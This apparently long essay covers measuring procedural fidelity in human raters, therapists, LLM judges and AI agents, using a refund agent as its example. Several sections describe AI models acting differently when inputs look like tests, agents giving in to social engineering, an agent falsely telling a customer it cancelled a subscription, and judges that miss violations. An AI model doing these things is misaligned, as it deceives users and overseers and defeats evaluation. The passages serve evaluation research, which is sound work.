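In *Applying the Vertically Integrated Project Model to Youth-Inclusive Social Media Coding*, one coder of short nicotine-related videos said they kept entering what a colleague would probably think. "You don't think of the codebook," the coder explained. The shop's raters could drift in a similar way if they discussed refund traces over lunch and agreed that "fine, whatever" counts as consent. Their kappa would rise, but they would also pass more bad refunds.

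#### Keeping human raters on the manual

Gutermann and colleagues tried to prevent drift by having their two raters compare scores on every fifth video and discuss the differences. The raters did not change their scores afterwards, so the reliability figures still came from independent judgements. Other teams hold recalibration meetings, often monthly, in which everyone scores the same session.

These meetings can stop raters from drifting apart, but without an outside standard they may encourage consensual drift, in which the raters' scoring shifts together. The meetings should therefore include a few traces from an anchor set, with agreed scores and written reasons. When the raters all differ from an anchor score in the same direction, someone has to reread the protocol before deciding whether the raters or the anchor score is wrong, because the newer judgement is sometimes better.

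Hidden double-scoring can show how raters perform during routine work. In *Good role models?*, a study of how parents brush their teeth, every observer had qualified with an ICC of at least 0.90. Other examiners later rescored ten randomly chosen videos without seeing the first scores, which revealed drift in the observer who coded brushing movements. A team can do this with little extra effort by giving two raters the same trace without marking it as a duplicate. It can tell raters in advance that there will be duplicates, as long as it doesn't say which traces they are.

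If raters score January's traces in January and June's in June, any drift in their standards will look like a change in the agent. *The layer of lesson preparation delegated to AI predicts classroom discourse quality*, which followed 90 mathematics teachers through four rounds of filming, spread its six coders evenly across the rounds and adjusted for differences between them. This prevents a harsh coder from lowering the scores for one round. But if the coders scored the lessons in the order of filming, it would not catch all six becoming more generous over the year. Mixing old and new traces in random order solves that problem, but scoring then has to wait until the end of the period.

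Drift doesn't always happen. Agreement among Wildman's students rose from about 61% in the first two days to 69% in the last two. *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system* found minimal variation in coding over nine months, although it cites an earlier study of athletes' behaviour where coding shifted within a week. The amount of drift probably depends on the scale and the people, so a team has to measure its own.

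### Therapists who move away from the manual

The people being rated can also change. Waller and Turner (2016), in *Therapist drift redux*, define therapist drift as failing to deliver a treatment, or delivering it poorly, despite having the training and resources to do it properly. This definition covers both therapists who never followed the manual and those who gradually stopped. Much of the evidence they review compares different therapists at one time, so it is better for identifying who departs from the manual than for measuring how quickly they do so.

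Therapists drift partly because of what they know and believe. Few use treatment manuals even when they have easy access to them, and some think manuals stifle creativity. Most rate their own skill well above average, which gives them little reason to look for mistakes. They may also rely too heavily on a good relationship with the patient. A stronger relationship is associated with better results, but the correlations in two meta-analyses were only 0.22 and 0.26, and several studies suggest that patients' early improvement strengthens the relationship.

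Therapists' own anxiety is another cause of drift, particularly in exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear. Anxious therapists are less likely to ask patients to do difficult tasks, and Waller and Turner argue that soothing the patient also relieves the therapist. In one experiment, clinicians who had learned more about the possible harms of exposure made the therapy less demanding. The patient and therapist may both feel better after the session even though the therapist has left out the part of the treatment that works.

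Supervisors don't reliably correct this drift. They tend to rate the therapists they supervise more highly than independent judges do, and more highly than the therapists rate themselves. Waller and Turner suggest that supervisors may also avoid difficult conversations. Waller and Turner recommend that therapists use disorder-specific rating scales, track whether their patients' results are improving or declining, and act immediately when they notice that they have dropped a step.

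Observation can temporarily hide a therapist's drift. *Observe Before You Leap* cites a study in which people washed their hands 35% more when an observer was present than when only a motion sensor hidden in the soap recorded them. Such reactions are called the Hawthorne effect. The review *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* reports that the effect is largest under direct observation and depends on the observer's authority. This is a concern for clinics where a supervisor sits in on the session.

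According to *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, systematic reviews have found that measuring people changes their behaviour only slightly on average, though the effect varies widely. Much of that evidence concerns questionnaires, which are less intrusive than an observer in the room. Reactions tend to fade as people get used to observation, so recording every session and choosing later which ones to score should show usual behaviour more accurately than an announced visit.

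### Judges that change with a new version or prompt

A provider can replace a language model with a new version, though the model itself doesn't get tired or relax on days without a check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open-weight judges on proposals for machine-learning research, and later tested an update from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. It used 48 proposals as anchors and a larger pool to check whether the anchors gave the right answer. The table gives changes in standard deviations of the scores.

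| Judge update | Change on anchors | Change on larger pool | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter, could be zero | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter | Not given |

Newer judges were not consistently stricter, so a team can't predict the direction of the change. Estimates from the anchors were close to the actual change on the pool for Qwen, too high for Gemma and too low for GPT.

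Some of the instability comes from sampling, the chance involved in generating text. To measure it, Zhang and Yang ran each open-weight version twice on the same pool. The update replaced 37% of Qwen's top proposals, only 12 points more than rerunning a single version did. It replaced 39% of Gemma's, 35 points more than a rerun did. Anyone who compares a single run of the old judge with a single run of the new one could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

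The average is especially misleading for Mistral. The new version gave 93% of the pool the same score but still wrote explanations specific to each proposal. Someone who read a few explanations would probably have thought the judge was working. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, did not help. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored some of the spread in scores, but much less than the old version had. The same model could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code, so a judge needs testing on the kind of material it will score.

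Changing a judge's prompt can affect its scores as much as changing the judge model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had judges score responses from AI assistants on five scales from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised the average on four scales by 0.02 to 0.07. Keeping Gemini 3.1 Pro but telling it to be stricter lowered the average on four scales by 0.04 to 0.15. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the strict prompt lowered the averages on all four scales by 0.10 to 0.23.

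A judge can also become less accurate without changing. *PromptOps* (2026) defines judge drift as a loss of agreement between a fixed judge and the intended human standard as the cases change. If the shop began selling furniture, its judge might misread conversations about collecting a sofa, even if it still scored every conversation about a kettle correctly. Old anchors can't reveal this, so people need to score some recent traces too. In *PromptOps*, researchers introduced drift and found that rewriting the judge's prompt with recent feedback could restore performance, but the best method and timing depended on the model and the budget.

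### Dividing a fall between the judge and the agent

Suppose the shop replaced its judge during a period when the refund agent's average score fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The old judge gave an anchor set of old traces an average of 0.80, and the new judge gives the same traces an average of 0.74.

| | Old judge, earlier period | New judge, later period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor traces, unchanged | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.06 |
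| The agent's live traces | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Difference, attributed to the agent | | | −0.04 |

The anchors are the same traces, so the 0.06 fall in their score must come from the judge. If the new judge is harsher by the same amount on every trace, it also accounts for 0.06 of the 0.10 fall in the live score. The other 0.04 comes from the agent, or from harder cases if the mix of customers has changed. Without the anchors, the shop might have blamed the agent for the whole fall.

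The subtraction works only if the shift is uniform, and Zhang and Yang found that it often isn't. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could fix both.

A mismatch between the anchors and the live cases could also reverse the shop's conclusion. Suppose the new judge scores ordinary refunds 0.12 lower than the old one did but scores orders above $200 the same. If half the anchors are ordinary refunds and half are orders above $200, their average falls by 0.06. But if 90% of live cases are ordinary refunds, the new judge lowers the live average by about 0.11 (0.90 × 0.12). That is slightly more than the whole fall in the live average, so the agent would not have become worse. The shop should therefore measure the judge's shift separately for each type of case and weight the shifts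 by how common each type is among live cases.

The number of anchors matters too. If the change in an anchor's score has a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% margin of error with 40 anchors is

1.96 × 0.15 / √40 ≈ 0.05

The judge's share of the fall could then be from about 0.01 to 0.11, so the shop could not tell whether the agent had changed. With 200 anchors, the range would narrow to about 0.04 to 0.08.

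Zhang and Yang propose checking three things before using a new judge. If most anchors get the same score, or the judge barely separates good ones from flawed ones, the team should not use it. If the ranking has changed by more than a rerun of either version would explain, the team should rescore the older material with the new judge or keep the old one. A simple correction is appropriate only if the ranking is intact and the scores have moved up or down together. Zhang and Yang estimate that these checks take about 200 calls to the judge. The thresholds are provisional because they were set after seeing some of the data.

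If a shop knows about a judge update in advance, it can avoid much of the problem by having the old and new judges score the same recent traces for a week. If the old judge is no longer available, the shop can run the new judge on traces the old one already scored and compare the new scores with the saved ones.

#### Noticing a silent change

Providers don't always announce updates, so Li mixes anchors, which are items with fixed human scores, into the judge's normal work and compares the judge's scores with the human ones. Running a statistical test after every new anchor makes a false alarm more likely, because each test is another chance for one. When Li did this with a standard test at the 5% level, it raised an alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

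Li instead keeps a running total for each scale and direction. It starts at 1, and after each anchor the software multiplies it by

1 + λ × (usual gap − new gap)

Here the gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ is a weight chosen from earlier results. This version detects whether the judge has become harsher, and reversing the subtraction detects whether it has become more lenient. If the judge has not changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the probability that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks it. Five scales and two directions give ten totals, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%.

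The method needs many anchors to detect small changes. Li simulated runs of 1,200 live items in which Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the old judge after the first 300. With 50 anchors and one check every 20 items, the software detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. With 200 anchors and a check every five items, it detected the change in all 60 runs, and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries.

Too few anchors can also lead a team to misidentify why scores fell. In another test, Li made the judge much harsher and left the product unchanged. With the sparse anchors, the software attributed the drop to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the live scores set off an alarm before the anchors did. If both alarms go off close together, Li's rule attributes the drop to the judge, even if the product has also become worse. The shop would then have to correct the judge's scores and check the agent again.

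The human scores on the anchors can go out of date too. If the shop extended its return window to 45 days, a trace in which the agent refused a return on day 34 would change from right to wrong, and someone would have to rescore the anchors.

### Agents that lose their instructions

An agent's behavior can change from one month to the next because its provider has updated the model, and the shop can detect this by rerunning the same cases. It can also change within a single conversation. The protocol usually comes at the start of the text the model receives, followed by messages and tool results. As these accumulate, the model may give the protocol less weight, or the software may shorten older messages and drop a condition such as the $200 limit.

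Schabert and Peters found that agents followed procedures better when given one step at a time, which is consistent with this. But they didn't compare how well an agent follows the same rule early and late in a run, so the result could reflect the difficulty of long procedures rather than forgetting.

To tell whether an agent gets worse during a run, the shop should count violations per opportunity rather than failed runs, because a longer run has more opportunities for error. An agent with a constant 1% chance of breaking the protocol at each turn will break it at least once in about 5% of five-turn runs and 39% of fifty-turn runs (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

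A better test would make the same request at different points in a conversation. The shop could have a customer ask for a late refund at the start of 100 conversations, and after forty messages about other products in another 100. If the agent promised an exception in 3 of the short conversations and 15 of the long ones, the length or content of the conversation must have contributed. Repeating the return rule just before the request in another 100 long conversations would show whether a reminder helps. If it did, the software could insert the rule whenever a customer mentioned a return.

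An agent may also follow the procedure less closely after forty messages from a pleading customer than after forty neutral ones. This would resemble a therapist dropping a difficult exercise to keep the patient comfortable, although the causes Waller and Turner propose are specific to people. Testing with both kinds of conversation would separate the effect of length from the effect of pressure.

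### Agents that may recognise a test

Observers who knew about a check worked more carefully, and an AI model may also act differently when its input looks like a test. Many tests contain clues, such as placeholder names, unusually tidy records or a simulated customer who states every relevant fact in the first message. If the model's training included similar tests and rewarded strict compliance on them, the model could learn to comply more strictly whenever those clues appear, even without anything like a person's wish to impress an assessor.

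A gap between test scores and live scores is not enough to show that the agent is responding to signs of a test, since real customers are also vaguer, angrier and more varied. The shop could take real cases, remove the personal details and run each one with and without the usual signs of a test. The procedure and the correct decision would be the same in both versions, so a consistent difference in adherence would suggest that the agent was responding to those signs.

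The shop also has an advantage over Taplin and Reid, who had to mislead their observers to find out how they worked unchecked. Its software already records every live conversation, so the shop can choose which ones to score after the agent has finished. The agent may still behave as if someone is watching, but its input doesn't need to show whether a rater will read the conversation.

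## Testing whether a measure detects a broken procedure

A rater can give the same verdict every time and still approve runs that broke the procedure. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on τ²-bench and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge each one twice. The two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations and found 11 in which the agent had changed a record that it should have left alone under the policy, all of which the judge had passed.

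A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. Someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change, and the program doesn't check whether the change was the right one. In 25 other conversations, the agent made a required change but got its content or timing wrong, and the program passed all of them.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality being judged intact, and change it when an edit alters that quality. Meeting only the first condition proves little, because a judge that passes everything also meets it. The researchers tested seven judges on scientific claims, editing some claims to go further beyond the evidence and others only in style. After being adjusted to be about equally stable, the judges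 kept their verdict for 94.5% of the style edits but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that took a claim further beyond the evidence.

### Known-groups tests

In a known-groups test, evaluators score two sets of traces already known to differ in fidelity and check whether the scores differ too. Pillai and colleagues ran one when they compared CBT sessions with supportive contact. The shop could compare refund runs that followed the procedure with runs in which the agent issued the refund before checking identity. The coverage score described earlier would fail this test because it gives both groups 1.00.

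*Evaluation Theater*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a similar failure. Agents based on eight models worked in a simulated security operation, where they sometimes changed a verdict they had already given. The change was legitimate in 144 trials, and in the other 49 someone had manipulated the agent into it through social engineering. A completeness gate, which checked whether the agent's structured output had addressed the evidence, passed all 193 trials with a perfect score.

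Some agents wrote that they were suspicious before giving in. The researchers built another index from what the outputs said, since the gate had ignored their content. Given a random legitimate change and a random capitulation, the index would rank them correctly about 93% of the time. All the trials came from one simulated operation, so the index needs testing elsewhere. A refund form with boxes for "identity checked" and "date checked" could fail in the same way as the gate, since an agent can tick both boxes without checking anything.

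Gates can also block legitimate changes. Im tested one that reviewed each change before the agent made it, but the software gave the gate only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, this cut off the order's status, and the gate rejected a legitimate change five times. Testing the gate on requests known to be legitimate would have exposed the fault.

Passing a known-groups test is weak evidence that a measure detects violations if the groups also differ in other ways. If most of the broken runs involve expensive orders or long arguments, the measure could separate the groups by price or length alone.

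### Planting violations in copies of good runs

Researchers can remove those other differences by copying a good run and breaking one step. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did this with a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A script carried out each request correctly. A program then made one edit to a copy, such as removing the eligibility check or adding an invented promise to the reply, and reran the tool calls so that their results were genuine. This produced 300 broken runs of six kinds, which the judges scored along with 100 good ones.

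Four kinds of edit left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and this reply still flagged 34% to 76% of the broken runs, depending on the kind of edit. It could not have detected the violations, because it received the same text for the original runs, many of which it also flagged. When Mohammadi reran the test on newer software, the range fell to 20% to 26%, though the judge's input had not changed.

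To correct for this, Mohammadi calculates

paired discrimination = share of broken runs flagged − share of their originals flagged

| Judge | Broken runs flagged | Good runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Eight coded rules | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |

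The last column compares each broken run with its original, using only pairs where the judge scored both runs, so it isn't simply the difference between the other two columns. The Llama judge found nearly every violation by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

The Qwen judge that checked every step found all the violations that left the reply unchanged, but it rarely checked the reply itself. It caught an invented voucher offer all eight times, but caught the other three invented promises only once in 42 runs. In one run, the agent falsely told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, and the judge went through all six steps and approved the run. A judge may recognise one wording and miss the rest, so a test of the refund scale's item on promised exceptions needs many different promises.

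A planted violation also has to break the original rule. When Yang and colleagues altered their agent's guidelines, they excluded changes that an agent could follow while still obeying the original. For example, an agent told to offer "only 2 options" still obeys a rule that allows up to three. The researchers then read 256 of the violations that GPT-5 missed. In 70%, GPT-5 had matched the agent's message to the wrong guideline, and in another 16% it had accepted something similar to what the guideline required. Asking about one item at a time, as the refund scale does, might prevent some of the matching errors.

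Violations that agents commit unprompted may be harder to detect than planted ones. Mohammadi let a Qwen model handle 60 requests, and the coded rules and outcome check flagged 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The 7 runs it missed all ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, and none of the planted ones did. Thirteen runs are too few for a precise comparison, but a team that tests its judge only on planted violations could easily overestimate how many real ones it will catch.

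### Varying tone and conduct separately

If every good trace in a test is friendly and every broken one is curt, a judge can get a high score by rating friendliness. The shop can prevent this by writing a warm and a curt version of each trace, with the same facts and tool calls, and including both versions of the good run and of the run without an identity check. Suppose a judge scores 40 traces of each type on the identity item:

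| | Warm messages | Curt messages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent verified identity | 2 of 40 flagged | 10 of 40 flagged |
| Agent skipped the check | 22 of 40 flagged | 34 of 40 flagged |

The judge flagged 70% of the runs that skipped the check and 15% of the runs that did it, a difference of 55 percentage points. But it also flagged 55% of the curt runs and 30% of the warm ones, a difference that should be close to zero. If the shop had tested only warm runs that did the check and curt runs that skipped it, the judge would have appeared to catch 85% of violations with a 5% false alarm rate.

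Results can mislead a judge in the same way, so it helps to compare runs that all reached the right answer. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) tested fifteen language models and three scoring models as evaluators of decisions made under written rules. When every decision was correct, they struggled to tell complete justifications from incomplete ones.

Rewording the protocol without changing its meaning shouldn't change the verdict either. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek judge that ruled three times that an agent had acted safely when it republished copyrighted health information. When the researchers reworded the policy to put its exception for authorised use first, the judge called the same run unsafe. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a shop can check its own judge by rewording the refund protocol and scoring the same traces again.

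### Swapping the protocol

Changing what the protocol requires should change what the agent does. Suppose a test shortens the shop's return window from 30 days to 14. A kettle delivered 20 days ago is a useful case because it qualifies for a refund only under the old rule. A kettle delivered 10 days ago qualifies under both rules and one delivered 34 days ago qualifies under neither, so those cases can't show whether the agent read the new rule. If the agent refunds the kettle delivered 20 days ago in 95 of 100 runs under the 30-day rule and 60 of 100 under the 14-day rule, the new text changed what it did in some runs, but in most it still gave a refund the protocol no longer allowed.

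The shop can test differentiation directly by keeping the agent, customer and order fixed and changing one sentence of the protocol. In a therapy trial, researchers instead compare sessions from two treatments, which usually involve different patients and often different therapists. If the sessions look alike, as they partly did in the US depression trial, researchers can't easily tell whether the therapists ignored their manuals, the manuals overlap or the scale can't detect the difference.

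Xiwei Chen's *Entropy Jurisprudence*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, tested whether six models applied a formula they had been given. The formula, *E* = *H* × *R*, measures the harm in a moral case by multiplying two numbers. All six models scored 50% accuracy on a test modelled on the moral benchmark ETHICS, but they reached their verdicts very differently. Qwen3 applied the formula reliably, even when it led to a harmful conclusion. Gemma3 ignored the numbers and returned a guilty verdict 97.5% of the time. Llama3 sometimes made up numbers far outside the permitted range, which let it make the formula fit the verdict.

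A model that always says "guilty" will be right half the time if half the defendants are guilty, so identical accuracy is less surprising than it sounds. The 720 original trials covered only four cases, so the labels for the three models may also be too simple. Xiwei Chen later added 2,400 trials and found that rewording the prompt could change how often a model applied the formula by as much as 72.5 percentage points. Llama3 applied it 82.5% of the time when asked to work in numbered steps, but 22.5% when asked to reason in a freer format. In cases near the middle of the scale, Qwen3's numbers matched the expected ones 20% of the time, compared with 71% for Gemma3's. The extended version therefore makes the narrower claim that procedural fidelity is measurable and depends on both the model and the framing.

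Judges also need to be tested with a protocol swap. A refund for the 20-day-old kettle is correct under one return window and wrong under the other, so the judge's verdict on the same trace should change with the protocol it receives. Im's results suggest that some judges would fail this test. Giving GPT-4.1-mini the policy document barely changed its agreement with the human labels, and it still accepted all 11 forbidden changes. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, caught 5 of the 11 without the policy and all 11 with it. But with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people had judged fully correct, up from 11 without it, so it had become stricter without getting better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

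On policy compliance, every automatic method in Im's main comparison agreed with the human labels less often (60–67%) than a rule that called everything compliant would have (69%). Unreliable labels may explain part of this, since the two labelers had a kappa of only 0.31 on this question, even after they met to agree on its meaning.

### Making the procedure longer

Researchers can also make the procedure progressively harder and see where execution fails. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models lists of simple calculations, such as adding two earlier results or dividing one by another. The lists had 5 to 95 steps, and a program computed the correct result of each. The models could not use a calculator. On average, they gave the right final answer for 63% of the shortest lists and 20% of the longest.

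Longer lists offer more chances for error, but the kinds of error also changed. Among the ten models that usually showed their work, the share of first errors that came from losing track of the procedure, rather than from arithmetic, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as the lists grew. These errors included using the wrong earlier result and skipping a step. Models also made more mistakes when a step relied on results from further back.

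Panda and colleagues scored the same outputs in several ways, so their results are useful for comparing measures. One method counted the steps a model had written out, but only 37% of the outputs with exactly the right number of steps had every step correct. Checking the final answer also missed errors. For seven of the ten models, the final answer was correct despite an earlier wrong step in 12–20% of cases.

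Some of those wrong steps may only have been rounding errors. Panda and colleagues allowed an error of 0.1% per step, and Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, completed an average of 52% of the steps before its first mistake. With an allowance of 1%, it completed 85%. These rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models or about agents with tools, but the test design is easy to reuse. A shop could add steps to its refund protocol and check whether its fidelity score falls as violations per step increase.

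### When violations are rare

The share of a judge's flags that are false alarms depends on how rare violations are and on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of broken runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. Suppose 5% of 1,000 refund traces break the protocol, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. On average, it would produce these results:

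| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the protocol | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Followed the protocol | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| Total | 87.5 | 912.5 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 87.5 flagged traces, or 46%, are real violations. Good runs outnumber broken ones 19 to 1, so the judge's small error rate on good runs produces more flags than its high detection rate on broken ones. If the judge caught every violation, only 51% of its flags would be correct. Raising its specificity to 99% instead would bring that figure to 81%.

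Proving that a judge has such high specificity requires testing it on many good runs. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 good runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 3.6%. If 5% of live runs were broken, between 55% and 100% of its flags would be correct.

#### Recovering the true rate

The shop can't report 8.75% as its violation rate, because that figure includes the false alarms and leaves out the missed violations. If *r* is the true rate, then

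flagged share = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

Solving for *r* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

*r* = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund traces, the formula gives (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%, which is the true rate.

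The denominator is the share of broken runs flagged minus the share of good runs flagged, much like Mohammadi's paired discrimination. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this difference is small. If it is zero, the judge's flags contain no information about the true rate.

When violations are rare, small errors in the specificity greatly change the estimated rate. The same 87.5 flags would imply a true rate of 2.4% if the judge's specificity were 93%, and 7.5% if it were 97%. A test with 40 good traces can't distinguish between these values, because a judge that passes 38 of them could have a specificity anywhere from about 83% to 99%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) therefore included the uncertainty in both error rates when it calculated intervals for its corrected figures, and a shop should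 do the same.

The error rates also have to hold on live traces. Suppose a judge catches 88% of planted violations but only 46% of natural ones, roughly as Mohammadi's judge did with early stops. With a specificity of 95% and a true violation rate of 5%, it would flag 7.05% of live traces. A team that used the 88% figure to correct the flagged rate would estimate that 2.5% of traces contain violations, half the true rate.

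*Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge monitoring transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. If a judge with that sensitivity flags 10% of cases, about half of all cases could be defective. This estimate is rough because the researchers measured detection of patterns rather than individual messages. They also point out that when a judge flags nothing, an operator without some traces scored by people can't tell whether the agent made no mistakes or the judge missed them all.

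### A test for the refund scale

The earlier qualification test called for 40 traces that break each item and 40 that don't. The shop can make that test more informative, without making it longer, by creating each broken trace from one of the good ones. It can then add a few checks:

| Check | Material | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Planted violations | For each adherence item, 40 good runs and a copy of each that breaks the item | At least 36 copies and at most 2 originals fail the item |
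| Tone | Warm and curt versions of 20 of those pairs | The same adherence scores for both versions |
| Competence | For each competence item, 20 conversations rewritten to fit the anchors for 0, 3 and 6 | Scores that rise in that order |
| Protocol swap | 40 refunds of orders delivered 15 to 30 days earlier, scored under a 30-day and a 14-day window | The date item passes under the first and fails under the second |
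| Live traces | 400 chosen at random and read by people | Detection and false-alarm rates close to those in the planted test |

Each copy should break as few items as possible. Removing `get_order` would break both the item on opening the order and the item on reading the date. To test the date item alone, the shop should leave the call in and change the delivery date in the record to 34 days ago. The copies for promised exceptions should use at least ten different wordings, and the copies for the items on orders above $200 need orders above that amount.

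Reading the live traces takes the most time. At ten minutes each, 400 traces would take four raters nearly 17 hours apiece. If 5% of the traces break the protocol, the sample would contain only about 20 violations, which is enough to show whether a judge misses most natural violations but not to measure its sensitivity precisely. The 380 or so compliant traces would give a more useful estimate of its specificity.

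Human raters should also score the copies with planted violations, without knowing which runs are copies. If they too miss the violations of an item, the shop should rewrite that item or show raters more of the trace.

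## Therapy chatbots scored on clinicians' scales

A therapy chatbot has a treatment manual to follow, much as the refund agent has its protocol. Researchers have begun to score chatbots on the scales that clinicians use for human therapists. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) notes that most earlier comparisons rated isolated replies. Raters can tell from one reply whether a chatbot sounds kind, but not whether it set an agenda and kept to it.

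The newer studies seem to contradict each other. Depending on which one it read, a clinic might conclude that chatbots abandon the treatment when patients are most distressed, deliver it nearly as well as the average therapist, or outperform therapists.

### Comforting patients during exposure therapy

Prolonged exposure is a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In its central phase, patients recount a traumatic memory and stay with the distress it brings, while the therapist says little beyond asking them to rate that distress. Patients learn from experience that they can bear the memory without someone soothing them. A therapist who calms them too soon reinforces their habit of avoiding the memory.

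In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would let patients stay with that distress. They gave four models 250 moments from synthetic exposure sessions, covering 20 types of trauma, and had three other models judge the replies. The judges also saw a reference reply from a system trained on the protocol. They scored each reply on six points, including whether it acknowledged the patient's distress, whether it was appropriate for a therapist following the protocol, and whether it kept to the current phase of treatment. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1, with the number of scenarios in brackets.

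| Model | Acknowledgement, highest severity (6) | Fidelity, routine (12) | Fidelity, distress (57) | Fidelity, near crisis (175) | Fidelity, highest severity (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

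At the three lower levels of severity, every model scored at least 0.90 for acknowledging distress. At the highest level, the judges rated Qwen as acknowledging distress every time but never following the protocol. Appropriateness scores fell to between 0.22 and 0.33 for three of the models, while Sonnet scored 0.72.

In one scenario, a patient remembers sitting frozen in a car after a crash, facing oncoming traffic. The reference reply only asks for a distress rating. Qwen told the patient they were safe in the room and asked them to take a slow breath. This would be kind in most conversations, but during exposure it draws the patient away from the memory. Because the reference reply contains no comforting words, an agent could gain points for acknowledgement with the same sentence that broke the protocol.

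Judges flagged this kind of premature calming 139 to 173 times for each model except Sonnet. They also flagged 274 cases in which a model mentioned crisis lines or emergency services during a controlled exercise. Gemini accounted for 139 of those and Sonnet for 2. In another 49 cases, Gemini treated a patient's memory as a live emergency. For example, it told a patient recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of authorities on the scene.

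Searching for set phrases would have missed much of the premature calming. "You are safe" appeared in 34% to 42% of the replies from Sonnet, Qwen and Gemini but in only 1.6% of those from GPT-OSS, which had the most flags for premature calming.

BN and colleagues plausibly blame safety training for the failures, because it rewards models for reducing distress and pointing people to help. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, describe the underlying problem as a therapeutic paradox, since painful feelings can be a necessary part of getting better. A refund agent rewarded in training for soothing customers could make a similar mistake by promising an upset customer an exception. But BN and colleagues did not compare any model with a version that lacked safety training, so their experiment can't show that the training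 caused the failures.

#### Six scenarios and no clinicians

The zeros come from only six scenarios, and a model that followed the protocol in a third of such cases would still fail all six about 9% of the time (0.67⁶). The larger groups support a more modest conclusion, that fidelity fell for all four models between the 57 distress scenarios and the 175 near-crisis ones. The drop was 0.07 for Sonnet and 0.16 to 0.24 for the others.

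The severity labels may also be wrong. BN and colleagues define the highest level as acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and GPT-5.4 sorted the scenarios by severity. But their only printed example from that level is the hostage memory, in which the patient describes a past event. GPT-5.4 may have mistaken a memory for an emergency, as Gemini did in its reply. If a patient were about to harm themselves, a therapist should probably stop the exercise, so a fidelity score of zero would not be a failure.

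No clinician rated any of the replies, and the three judges often disagreed. Their kappa was 0.87 for acknowledgement and 0.61 for fidelity, but only 0.27 for appropriateness. Their agreement on whether a reply gave false reassurance was no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6's appropriateness scores averaged 0.52, while GPT-5.4's averaged 0.90. In 396 cases, Opus rejected a reply that GPT-5.4 approved.

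BN and colleagues read these disagreements and concluded that Opus had recognised the exposure exercise, while GPT-5.4 had scored the replies as ordinary supportive conversation. If so, GPT-5.4 made a mistake similar to the one it was meant to detect. Exposure therapists could have tested this explanation by scoring a few dozen replies. Until someone does that, the fidelity results are more trustworthy than the appropriateness results, although the judges may partly have been scoring how closely a reply resembled the reference.

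Favouritism between related models probably explains little of Sonnet's lead. Across all six points, Opus, which comes from the same company as Sonnet, scored it 0.22 above the average of the other three models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored it 0.18 above.

#### A second test with explicit instructions

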